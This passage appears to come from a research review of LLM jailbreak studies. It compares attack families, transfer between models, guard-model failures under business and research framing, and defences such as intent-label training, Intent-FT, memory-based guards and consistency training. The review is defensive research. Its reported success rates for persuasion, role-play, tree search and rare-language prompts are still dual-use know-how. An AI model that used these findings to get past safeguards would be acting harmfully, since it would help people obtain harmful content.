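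The third kind of evidence concerns *transfer*, when a prompt that works on one model also works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 attack strategies on 313 requests with 20 open models. They sampled ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in total, and a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. They measured a prompt's strength by the average score of the first model's ten answers, and counted it as transferred if at least one of the second model's ten answers scored 0.5 or more.

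The researchers also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts, by checking whether both models placed the same prompts close together. A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on the other when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, and the relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When they trained one model on another's answers to harmless prompts, the two became more similar and shared more weaknesses, which suggests that similarity itself increases transfer.

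Part of the transfer may come from the requests rather than the attacks. If most models answer mild requests and refuse severe ones, the same prompts will tend to succeed across models even if the wrappers have no effect. A request term such as uᵣ would separate the effect of the request from that of the attack. The success measure is also lenient, since a prompt needs to succeed only once in ten tries.

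| Study | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | Do signs of success for known attacks predict success for a new attack on the same model? | Often not |
| Ball and colleagues | Can a direction from one kind of attack help block another kind? | Yes, for many kinds |
| Angell and colleagues | Does the same prompt work on another model? | More often if it is strong and the models are similar |

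All three results can be true. Two similar models may both be vulnerable to a role-play prompt and to an encoded prompt, even if the two weaknesses have different causes. A tester can therefore expect some results to carry over to a closely related model, but should not use results for one technique to predict results for another.

### Professional framing and guard models

A guard model fails when it marks a harmful prompt as safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly released guards on 1,445 prompts. The table shows how often they failed, averaged over all ten.

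| Category | Prompts | Marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Business framing (new) | 28 | 87.3% |
| Cases at the edge of the policy (new) | 10 | 87.8% |
| Subtle social engineering (new) | 10 | 82.2% |
| Multi-step prompts (new) | 10 | 81.1% |
| Research framing (new) | 47 | 73.8% |
| Jailbreaks collected from users (public) | 401 | 45.9% |
| Classified jailbreak techniques (public) | 299 | 45.0% |
| Openly harmful requests (public) | 100 | 7.8–24.4%, by category |

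The guards missed prompts with business or research framing far more often than the older public jailbreaks. That fits the finding that models respond strongly to an openly stated harmful purpose. But all the prompts in the first five rows were new, while those in the last three were public, so the guards' developers may have trained on the public ones or on similar text. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether the guards missed the new prompts more often because the intent was concealed or because the wording was unfamiliar.

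The combined effect can be large. Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy was 91.0% on public prompts and 33.8% on new ones. Judging by the published totals, it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the difference isn't due to the public set containing many more harmless prompts.

Some of the new prompts may be wrongly labelled harmful. One published example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which someone responsible for staff training might ask. A guard that allows this question counts as failing. The labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89, but they could agree without any evidence of the sender's purpose.

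The small categories also add uncertainty. Ten guards judging ten prompts produce 100 results, but a single unusual prompt can affect ten of them. A better comparison would use equal numbers of new prompts for each of business framing, role-play and obfuscation, all made from the same harmful requests.

### Attack families on recent Claude models

Franco tested much newer systems, Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. The rates below require agreement from at least four of the five judges.

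| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewriting | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

The fixed transformations include encodings, ciphers, splitting, a role-play template and an encyclopedia-style frame. The tests of repeated refinement covered only some types of harm, which differed between the two models, so the rates from these tests are less comparable than the others.

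These families describe how a program produces a prompt more than what the prompt contains. Tree search can use persuasion, role-play or a false purpose, and the persuasive rewrites also include role-play and hypothetical scenarios. One attempt at tree search also explores several prompts and uses the model's replies to choose among them, while persuasive rewriting gets one try with no feedback. The table therefore can't show whether persuasion is a weaker feature than those tree search discovered.

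The four families include no plain requests. Some of the 7,826 requests ask for things such as financial or medical advice, where a model might give an answer that the judges consider harmful even without an attack. The rates therefore show how often each attack ended in a harmful answer, but not how much the attack contributed.

The effect of persuasion differed greatly among the three models. Its odds of success were 0.33 times those of tree search on Opus 4.8, 0.08 times on Fable 5 and 0.86 times on Fable 5.1. The θₖₘ terms in the regression would capture this difference, which a single average for persuasion would hide.

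Some of the apparent differences come from how often the models replied. Opus 4.8 returned text for 91.0% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5.1 for 76.4% and Fable 5 for 56.1%. The next table counts only attempts that received a reply.

| Attack family, replies only | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

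Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 disappears under tree search, but the large differences under persuasion remain. The first table is still the right one for measuring how often an attacker gets a harmful answer, since an empty reply gives the attacker nothing. The second table helps with diagnosis, but each model replied to a different set of prompts, and those Fable 5 answered may have been unusually mild or well disguised.

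Persuasion succeeded 597 times on Fable 5.1 and 33 times on its predecessor, an 18-fold increase. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase, because the success of a one-try attack depends entirely on how well it is written. Sending the same saved prompts to both models would show whether the newer attack-writing model contributed.

The judging rule also affects comparisons between models. Opus 4.8 had the highest failure rate of the three if one or two judges were enough to count a failure, but Fable 5.1 had the highest if at least three had to agree. Fable 5 had the lowest failure rate however many judges had to agree.

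### Rankings that hold across models

The most consistent result is that readable rewriting succeeds more often than familiar ways of altering text. On Opus 4.8, six fixed transformations per request succeeded 80 times in total, so they worked on at most 1.0% of requests, while a single persuasive rewrite worked on 3.0%. For Fable 5, the figures are at most 0.2% for the fixed transformations and 0.4% for the rewrite. In version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template attacks on open-weight models also did much better than encodings. Minerva's results point the same way but aren't conclusive.

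The ranking is reasonably well supported for common encodings and misspellings, but not for obfuscation as a whole. Gemma 7B complied with SORRY-Bench requests far more often in Malayalam than in English, so a less common language can be more effective than most rewording. A new cipher may also work on a model that has learned to refuse the familiar ones.

Neither role-play nor persuasion consistently ranks above the other. On Minerva they were less than a point apart. An old role-play template can still work on a weak model, but the template in Franco's fixed transformations belongs to a family that almost never succeeded on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. Persuasion's success rate went from 0.42% to 7.63% between two versions of the same model line. None of these studies compares matched role-play and persuasion versions of the same requests.

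The best individual technique varies even among models of similar size. Kirch and colleagues found the following success rates for their 35 methods.

| Model | Median method | Best method | Type of best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | Encyclopedia-style frame |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | Claimed developer mode |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | Prescribed opening for the answer |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | Over 90% | Role-play persona |
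| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | Over 60% | Prescribed opening for the answer |

Four methods came first across five models. Choosing the highest of 35 measured rates somewhat exaggerates the best method's lead, but the gaps between the median and the best method are too large for chance alone to explain. A test with only one example of each technique could easily miss the one that works on a particular model.

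Attacks that adapt to a model's replies also did better than fixed ones on both Claude models tested against all four families. This result ranks attackers but doesn't show which features led to the failures. To find out, a tester can label the prompts that the search found and the ones it abandoned, then send both sets unchanged to every model. Each prompt then gets the same number of tries, and the regression can estimate which features predict failure.

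## Training and prompting with intent and technique labels

Once a team has labelled its prompts, it can train a model to write the labels, put the list of labels into a guard model's instructions, or use the labels to look up similar past attacks. Researchers have mostly used intent labels for training and technique labels for the other two purposes, so it is hard to say which kind works better. A few experiments show how much one kind helps.

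### What each label teaches

The table shows what a model would learn to write in response to the earlier prompt, which asks the model to play a retired banker and write a letter to deceive bank customers.

| Training set | Guard model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Undifferentiated | "Harmful" | A refusal |
| Technique labels | "Role-play framing; harmful" | A note that the prompt uses role-play, then a refusal |
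| Intent labels | "The user wants a usable letter for deceiving bank customers; harmful" | A statement of that aim, then a refusal |

The model can't decide whether to refuse from a technique label alone. If the retired banker writes to warn customers about fraud, the technique is still role-play, but the intent is now harmless. A technique label is the same for every topic, so it may help the model recognise a familiar disguise on a new request. An intent label may help more when only the disguise is new.

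A guard that writes the intent i before the harm label y for a prompt x works in two steps:

p(i, y | x) = p(i | x) × p(y | x, i)

It can therefore fail by misreading the intent, or by reading the intent correctly and still choosing the wrong harm label.

### How AIMS was built

*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of intent labels. Its dataset, AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety), contains 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless prompts. To find hard cases, the team trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the collection, applied them to the rest, and kept prompts that the classifiers together rated 35% to 65% likely to be harmful. WildGuardMix labels 70.1% of the selected prompts as adversarial.

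Six students with training in language processing then wrote a one-sentence intent for each prompt and rated its harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to harmful or safe. Under the guidelines, the students had to name the user's main goal, assume nothing about motives beyond what the text supports, and leave out the type of jailbreak, so AIMS has no technique labels. In one prompt, the user casts the model as a sharpshooter in a grim future and asks how to aim better in a video game, and the intent label mentions only the gaming tips.

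The final set has 1,724 annotations, and 225 prompts had more than one coder. The coders agreed moderately on whether prompts were harmful or safe (kappa = 0.55), on a set chosen for its difficulty. They disagreed with the original WildGuardMix label on 27.5% of the prompts.

The human coders' intent sentences had an average similarity of 0.62 to one another, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. Sentences written by Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity of only 0.50 to the human ones, so a small model not trained for the task was a poor substitute for the coders.

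The coders saw only the prompt, so the intent labels record what a careful reader would infer, not what the user planned. Coders could also flag a prompt for removal if it was too ambiguous, and the researchers dropped most of the 222 discarded annotations for this reason. The data therefore lacks some of the prompts whose purpose was hardest to infer.

### Four training methods

Ferrao and colleagues trained small guard models on these annotations in four ways. The simplest was ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learned to write the human intent followed by the harm label.

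For preference learning, the fine-tuned model generated other intents for each prompt and then predicted the harm label that followed from each one. The preferred answer was always the human annotation. In one variant, the rejected answers were those whose intent led to the wrong harm label. In the other, the rejected answers had the right label, but a judge model had judged that their intent misrepresented the user's goal.

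For distillation, a larger "teacher" model wrote a short piece of reasoning for each prompt, and a smaller "student" model learned to imitate that reasoning. The teacher always received the correct harm label. In all three versions, the student learned to write the reasoning and the label. Two versions added an intent, supplied by the teacher in one and by the human coders in the other.

In reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, each with reasoning, an intent and a harm label. The full reward was a product:

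R = format × label × length × intent

The label term is 0 for a wrong harm label, so a well-described intent can't make up for a wrong decision. The length term halves the reward if the intent is much shorter or longer than the human version. The intent term is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on a judge model's rating of how well the intent matches the human version. An otherwise perfect answer with a badly wrong intent earns a tenth of the full reward.

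### Intents added to the same prompts

The researchers compared fine-tuning with and without intents on the same prompts and harm labels. They measured F1 for harmful prompts, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The table gives the average for Llama 3.1 8B on two validation sets.

| | Label only | Intent, then label |
|---|---|---|
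| Before fine-tuning | 0.631 | 0.670 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.668 | 0.750 |

Fine-tuning with intents scored 0.082 higher than fine-tuning without them. Asking a model that had not been fine-tuned to state an intent raised its score by 0.039. Nearly half of the 0.082 gain may therefore come from having the model describe the request before deciding, which requires no human intent labels.

Longer answers alone probably don't explain the rest. The untrained model scored 0.687 when it reasoned step by step before giving a label, well below 0.750. But nobody trained a version that wrote a neutral sentence, such as a summary of the topic, in place of the intent. The researchers also chose each version's learning rate using the same validation sets, so both fine-tuned scores may be slightly high.

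The reinforcement-learning comparison controls for more factors. Both versions used the same prompts, wrote reasoning and stated an intent. One was rewarded only for the format and the harm label, while the other was trained with the full reward. The table shows their F1 scores on five external test sets.

| Test set | Main contents | Label reward | Label and intent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Many disguised requests | 0.871 | 0.863 |
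| XSTest | Harmless prompts that sound harmful, with harmful contrasts | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | A broad range of harm categories | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | Real user conversations | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Typical moderation categories | 0.798 | 0.809 |
| **Average** | | **0.818** | **0.836** |

The 95% intervals for the averages run from 0.807 to 0.830 and from 0.824 to 0.847. The gain is 0.018, with an interval from about 0.002 to 0.034 if the two estimates are treated as independent. That interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs. When training started from the fine-tuned model instead of the original one, the full reward reached only 0.826, so a change in the set-up can remove over half of the gain.

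Nearly all of the improvement came from XSTest and ToxicChat. On WildGuardTest, where disguised prompts are common, the intent reward slightly lowered the score. These results are better evidence that intent labels help a guard model judge ordinary and alarming-sounding prompts than that they help it judge disguised ones.

### Weaker results from preference learning and distillation

The best preference-learning models scored 0.812 and 0.809 on the five test sets, against 0.792 for plain fine-tuning with intents. But each was the best of ten runs by validation score, and each run used a different pool of proposed intents. Across all ten pools, the variant that rejected label-changing intents averaged 0.795, only slightly above plain fine-tuning. The variant that rejected unfaithful intents, which targeted the quality of the intent most directly, averaged 0.786, slightly below plain fine-tuning.

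Errors by the judge may be part of the reason. In a sample of 100 comparisons, the judge and an expert agreed on whether to reject or keep an intent with a kappa of 0.48, and the expert disagreed with 28% of the judge's rejections. Some of the examples labeled as bad were therefore acceptable intents.

The researchers tested distillation on 12 teacher-student pairs, comparing two versions with intents and one without. A version with intents did best in nine pairs, and in six of those the intents were human-written. But if all three versions were equally good, one with intents would still come first in about eight pairs.

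A separate distillation test is more informative because it kept the teacher, student and prompts fixed and changed only the annotations. The average F1 was 0.800 with the original WildGuardMix labels, 0.811 with the new human harm labels, and 0.822 when the human intents were added. Half of the gain came from relabelling prompts as harmful or safe, which a team could also do for a set with no intent or technique labels.

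### Right intent, wrong decision

Ferrao and colleagues also read through the fine-tuned model's mistakes on WildGuardTest and found that 69% were harmful prompts marked safe. In these, the model often repeated the cover story as the intent, writing that the user wanted something "hypothetical" or "educational" and leaving out the harmful part. Training on human intents had not reliably taught it to identify the harmful request behind the cover story.

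ToxicChat had slightly more errors of the opposite kind. For a request to impersonate a data scientist, the fine-tuned model generated the correct intent but labeled it harmful. The reinforcement-learning model generated the same intent and labeled it safe. Teams that train on intents should therefore check the intent and the harm label separately, because either can be wrong when the other is right.

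At least one of three later models corrected 69% of the fine-tuned model's errors on WildGuardTest. That figure doesn't count new errors the later models made. Their F1 scores were between 0.851 and 0.863, against 0.856 for the fine-tuned model, so each must have introduced roughly as many errors as it fixed.

Some apparent errors may not be errors. In one request, someone claiming to be a civil engineer asked about demolishing a large old structure. The coders marked it as harmful, but every model called it safe and described the aim as a demolition guide, which the researchers concede is not obviously wrong.

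### Stating the intent before answering

A chat model can use the same idea by stating the user's intent before it replies. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) trained three models to do this with a method called Intent-FT. They took 100 disguised requests from WildJailbreak, a public training set that also contains the plain request behind each one. They gave a teacher model both versions, and it wrote out how the disguised prompt led to the plain request, followed by a safe reply. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they added 500 harmless prompts with intents and ordinary answers.

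Yeo and colleagues leave any verdict on whether a prompt is harmful out of the intent text, because a mistaken verdict could lead the model to refuse a harmless request. When the trained model is used, they end each prompt with a marker that makes it begin its response with the intent.

They tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. An attack counted as successful only if the judge rated the answer 10, the maximum harmfulness score. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each attack succeeded.

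| Model and defence | Repeated refinement | Optimised suffix | Fixed story template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no added defence | 88 | 90 | 49 |
| Llama, ordinary safety training | 98 | 92 | 37 |
| Llama, prompted to analyse intent | 32 | 17 | 0 |
| Llama, Intent-FT | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen, no added defence | 99 | 99 | 63 |
| Qwen, ordinary safety training | 100 | 94 | 5 |
| Qwen, prompted to analyse intent | 89 | 92 | 0 |
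| Qwen, Intent-FT | 22 | 49 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no added defence | 98 | 63 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary safety training | 96 | 48 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to analyse intent | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Intent-FT | 40 | 0 | 0 |

These are strong results, since repeated refinement had up to 45 tries per request. But the success rates don't show partly harmful answers. Under repeated refinement, GPT-4.1 mini's average harmfulness score was still 6.5 with Intent-FT, down from 9.9. With Intent-FT, Llama scored 3.8 and Qwen scored 4.0.

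Intent-FT changed accuracy little for two of the models on tests of school science, school maths and graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 mini's scores changed by between −1.3 and +0.6 points, and Qwen's rose by between 0 and 1.9. Llama's fell by 4.8, 2.2 and 1.6 points respectively. Intent-FT also reduced refusals of harmless XSTest prompts for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini, while ordinary safety training increased them substantially. For example, when a user asked how to "smash" an exam, the Intent-FT model identified the user's intent as doing well.

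The comparison with ordinary safety training doesn't isolate the effect of the intents, because the ordinary training set contained no disguised prompts. Llama's drop from 98% to 19% could come from the intents, the 100 disguised examples, or both. The suffix attack also had to be changed for Intent-FT models. It normally searches for text that makes a chosen opening word more likely, but these models always open with an intent, so Yeo and colleagues used a check for refusal phrases instead. This change may have weakened the attack.

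Two of their other experiments help to separate these explanations. Llama remained highly vulnerable when they trained it on the 500 harmless prompts with intents and no disguised ones. Adding disguised examples made harmful answers less common, and about 60 examples were enough for a robust defence. Training a model to state intents is therefore not enough if it has never been trained on disguised requests.

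They also trained two versions of a Llama model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, one with the intents and one without, using 20,000 general prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. Intents made the model much more resistant to repeated refinement and reduced over-refusal. If both versions used the same disguised prompts, as the description suggests, this is the closest to a matched test of intent labels in a chat model. But it doesn't separate the effect of the intent's content from the effect of writing extra sentences before answering.

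The intents also helped models that had not been trained to write them. Yeo and colleagues took prompts that had jailbroken the original models and added to each prompt the intent that an Intent-FT model had written for it. Most of these attacks then failed on Llama and nearly all failed on GPT-4.1 mini, but Qwen remained vulnerable. Any added text might disrupt a finely tuned attack, so this test needed a control with unrelated text of the same length.

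### Prompting GPT-5 with a taxonomy

Describing attack techniques in a guard model's prompt can improve its detection without any training. With the taxonomy of Giarrusso and colleagues in its prompt, GPT-5 detected jailbreak attempts in 78.0% of 91 dialogues, up from 65.9% without it. GPT-5 saw only the user's messages and had to name a technique or answer "benign". The table shows how its answers changed.

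| | Detected with taxonomy | Missed with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected without taxonomy** | 58 | 2 |
| **Missed without taxonomy** | 13 | 18 |

If the taxonomy had made no difference, a split as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. The gain was largest, at 29.4 points, for dialogues meant to make the model state falsehoods, and close to zero for those meant to obtain information that could cause non-physical harm.

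All 91 dialogues were successful jailbreaks, so the test can't measure false alarms. A long list of attack methods may have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation, harmful or not. Even a small increase in the false-alarm rate could outweigh the benefit. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are jailbreak attempts, raising detection by 12 points would catch 12 more of them, but raising the false-alarm rate by one point would flag 999 more innocent conversations.

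GPT-5 still missed most technique families when it had to name them, so the taxonomy may have helped it notice that something was wrong without helping it identify the technique. A tester could check this by adding harmless dialogues that use the same personas, stories and pleas, and by comparing the taxonomy with an equally long warning that names no techniques.

### Technique families in a guard's memory

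Choi and colleagues use their eight technique families to index the memory of their guard, Membrane. Each record has fields for technique, action and harm, and states when to block such a request and when to allow a similar harmless one. For a new prompt, the system retrieves the most similar records, a language model discards the irrelevant ones, and the guard uses the rest to make its decision. Building or updating the memory doesn't change the guard's weights.

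The researchers built the memory from 80 harmful HarmBench requests and 80 harmless counterparts. They tested it with six kinds of attack on 320 other requests, using Qwen3 8B as the guard. The guard let through none of the prompts with flipped characters or words and 0.3% of those rewritten as nested tasks, but 22.3% of the persuasive rewrites. It refused 2.9% to 6.1% of the harmless counterparts. On AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use software tools, it let through 53.2% of the persuasive prompts and refused 7.4% to 14.0% of the harmless tasks.

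Most of those harmless HarmBench counterparts looked ordinary, so they were easy to allow. Membrane refused 9.1% of the harmless prompts designed to sound harmful in XSTest and 33.5% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. Without its memory, the same guard refused 16.0% and 56.9%.

Choi and colleagues also added the parts of the system one at a time. Here F1 combines the share of harmful prompts blocked with the share of harmless prompts allowed, so it isn't comparable with the AIMS scores.

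| Version | HarmBench, harmful allowed | HarmBench, harmless refused | HarmBench F1 | AgentHarm F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without memory | 52.8% | 4.3% | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| With past prompts and verdicts | 42.4% | 1.9% | 71.5 | 75.9 |
| With structured, one-sided records | 15.5% | 13.7% | 85.0 | 76.1 |
| With two-sided decision criteria | 13.7% | 12.2% | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| With learning from harmful and harmless pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 91.0 | 81.2 |
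| With a check for relevance | 11.2% | 3.9% | 92.0 | 81.3 |

Replacing raw examples with structured records raised F1 by 13.5 points on HarmBench but only 0.2 on AgentHarm. It also made the guard refuse far more harmless prompts, until the paired examples corrected this. The structured records added the technique family along with several other fields, and no step adds or removes the family alone, so the scores support the record format as a whole rather than the technique label in particular.

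A memory built from one attack still worked fairly well against the others, with an average F1 of 80.8 compared with 92.8 on the attack it came from. Choi and colleagues attribute this to indexing the memory by technique, which groups attacks by mechanism instead of topic. A second memory with the same records indexed by topic would have tested that explanation.

They also fine-tuned the same guard on the examples used to build the memory, leaving out one attack at a time. The fine-tuned guard had an average F1 of 88.9 on the omitted attacks, compared with 84.8 for the fixed memory. But it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless prompts, while the memory refused 2.5% to 5.0%. Letting the memory learn during the test raised its F1 to 90.9, though it was then learning from the omitted attack itself. A developer who chose the memory would therefore see fewer needless refusals but miss more attacks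 at first. The comparison is only weak evidence about labels, because it also changes how the guard learns.

### From technique features to intent

Pan and colleagues try to connect intent and technique labels. Their Guardrail Advisor uses their causal graph of prompt features to recover the real intent of a disguised prompt. In principle, the graph could help by showing which parts of the prompt are disguise. If it links a positive persona and a long list of task steps to harmful answers, the Advisor can ignore both and identify the underlying request.

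They report that their causal approach outperforms non-causal ones. To tell whether the graph itself is responsible, a tester has to compare the extractor with the same model without the graph, on wrappers that weren't in the graph's training data. The recovered intent also has to improve the guard's decision, and the AIMS errors show that a correct intent doesn't guarantee this.

### Harm-category signals inside models

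Harm-category labels are a third option, and a study from September 2026 suggests that they carry information beyond "harmful" or "safe". For *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) examined three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal numbers for harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones, both in general and within 11 harm categories. They then subtracted the general harm signal from each category's signal:

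category remainder = v_c − (v_c · g) g

Here v_c is the signal for category c, and g is the general harm signal scaled to length 1. The remainder has no component along g.

Adding some of these remainders to the models' processing of harmless instructions made the models judge the instructions harmful. Hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models, while fraud and malware had little or none. Category rankings were very similar across models, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.97.

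The effect on refusal varied more between models and didn't always match the effect on judgement. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate raised harmful judgements by 60.6 points but caused refusals in 1.0% of cases. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgements by 5.1 points and caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. Training a model to name a harm may therefore not be enough to make it refuse, which fits the mismatch between intents and decisions in the AIMS guards.

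Park and colleagues changed the models' internal numbers rather than training on category labels, and their prompts had no wrappers. The results are a reason to test training with harm-category labels, particularly for hate and adult content, but they are not evidence that such training would stop jailbreaks.

### Separating labels from data, length and reasoning

The table shows what else changed in each comparison besides the label.

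| Comparison | Different prompts | More text | Added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrao and colleagues, fine-tuning with and without intents | No | One sentence | Possibly, through that sentence |
| Ferrao and colleagues, distillation with and without human intents | No | One sentence | No, both versions reason |
| Ferrao and colleagues, reinforcement learning with and without an intent reward | No | No added field, but only one version rewards length | No, both versions reason |
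| Yeo and colleagues, Intent-FT and ordinary safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Giarrusso and colleagues, GPT-5 with and without the taxonomy | No | Longer instructions | Not measured |
| Choi and colleagues, raw examples and structured records | No | Several new fields | Possibly, through those fields |

The reinforcement-learning comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of an intent label's content. Its gain of 0.018 is a more realistic estimate of what accurate intents add than the much larger differences in the Intent-FT table. The estimate applies to a guard model that already reasons about intent, and it includes any effect of the length reward.

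None of these experiments isolates the effect of training with a technique label. A team could measure it by training five copies of one model on the same prompts and harm labels. The copies would differ only in what they write before the harm label: nothing, a neutral sentence about the topic, the technique, the intent, or both the technique and the intent. The neutral sentence controls for the effect of extra text. The test set should use wrappers absent from training and include harmless requests in them. Each version needs several training runs because the differences may be only one or two points.

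## Training on varied attacks without labels

A model may learn to resist disguised requests by training on many different disguises, even if nobody labels them. People assign technique labels by reading the prompt, so the model could in principle find the same information in the text. Labels also cover only known techniques, and the next attacker may use a new one. If most disguises work by weakening the same internal signal, developers could strengthen that signal regardless of how the request is worded.

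The main argument for labels is that a model trained on limited data can learn a shortcut, such as refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. A label that separates the technique from the harm might prevent this, but training on harmless prompts written in the same style might also prevent it without labels.

### Four kinds of prompt in WildJailbreak

*WildJailbreak*, a set of about 262,000 prompts with answers, is the best-known test of variety. To build it, *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to find about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in real chat logs and grouped them into roughly 5,700 clusters. Language models then rewrote plain prompts, using two to seven randomly chosen tactics for each.

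| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| **Wrapped** | 82,728 | 78,706 |

The harmless plain prompts resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. The harmless wrapped prompts look like jailbreaks but have no harmful aim.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples plus 50,000 of each of the four kinds of WildJailbreak prompt. They also trained versions that left out two or three of the kinds, but none that left out only one. The table shows how often each version answered harmful prompts and refused harmless ones.

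| Safety data added | Plain harmful, answered | WildJailbreak attacks, answered | Older user-written jailbreaks, answered | Harmless plain, refused | Harmless wrapped, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrapped only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
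| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Plain harmful only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Wrapped harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

Training on plain prompts alone gave little protection against new WildJailbreak attacks, and a model trained only on wrapped prompts answered a fifth of plain harmful requests. When the training set included wrapped harmful prompts but no harmless ones, the model refused more than half of the harmless wrapped prompts. Its refusals of harmless plain prompts from XSTest hardly changed, so measuring over-refusal with XSTest alone would have missed the problem.

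Adding the harmless examples to the harmful ones also cut the success rate of older user-written jailbreaks from 36.7% to 14.0%. The model trained only on harmful prompts may have learned to recognise the style of the generated attacks, which the older jailbreaks don't share. Part of the gain could also come from training on more safety data, unless the researchers replaced the examples they left out of the harmful-only training set.

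Another version was trained on existing public safety data, including prompts from the same collection as the older jailbreaks. Those jailbreaks still succeeded 27.3% of the time, and the new WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 67.7% of the time. This suggests that more varied training data works better, although the researchers suspect that the public data also contained poorer answers.

The tactics served only as instructions to the models that wrote the prompts. Each training example contained a prompt and an answer, with no label naming the tactic. The results therefore support training on a broad range of tactics, but they don't show whether labels would help, because nobody trained a model on the same prompts with the tactics labeled.

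### Matching behaviour on plain and wrapped requests

*Consistency training* uses pairs of prompts, a plain request and the same request in a wrapper, and trains the model to treat both alike. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In output matching, the model answers the plain request, and training then makes it give the same answer to the wrapped one. Activation matching instead compares the model's internal numbers over the last tokens that the two prompts share:

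loss = average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(plain)‖² over layers and shared tokens

Here h is the state of the model in training, and h₀ is the state of the original model, which stays fixed.

Neither version needs technique labels. The researchers kept only pairs in which the original model refused the plain request and answered the wrapped one, leaving 830 to 1,330 examples per model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, output matching cut the attack success rate on the ClearHarm test set from 67.8% to 2.9%. The next table averages the results over two sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones that look harmful.

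| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Output matching | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Activation matching | 38.1% | 88.3% |

Output matching stopped more attacks but led to more refusals of harmless prompts. The extra refusals were partly due to the researchers' choice of training settings, since some other settings caused less over-refusal but improved safety less. The harmless sets contained only 191 prompts, so the 95% intervals for the last column overlap slightly.

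Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, found nearly the opposite ranking on five reasoning models. They trained the activation-matching and output-matching versions on the same pairs, about 100 per model, and then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded almost every time. Activation matching reduced its success rate to close to zero on three of the five models, while output matching was much less reliable.

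Shah and colleagues applied activation matching to only about six tokens around the start of the answer. In the role-play experiments, the distinction between harmful and benign requests had weakened at the same position. Output matching required imitating the model's whole written reasoning, which may be why it did worse here. Shah and colleagues measured usefulness with MMLU, a general knowledge test that doesn't measure whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

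In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to other problems. They trained Gemma 3 27B with biographical facts about one dictator, which can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. After output matching, the model no longer adopted the identity of any of 44 test personas, 43 of which were absent from training. But when they used activation-level methods to stop the model from showing distress after repeated rejection, it showed more distress and refused fewer ClearHarm requests.

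Consistency training still needs the plain request, which is much like an intent label because it states what the user wants without the wrapper. A team that makes its own prompts already has the plain request. For prompts collected from users, someone has to reconstruct it, which may take as long as writing an intent sentence.
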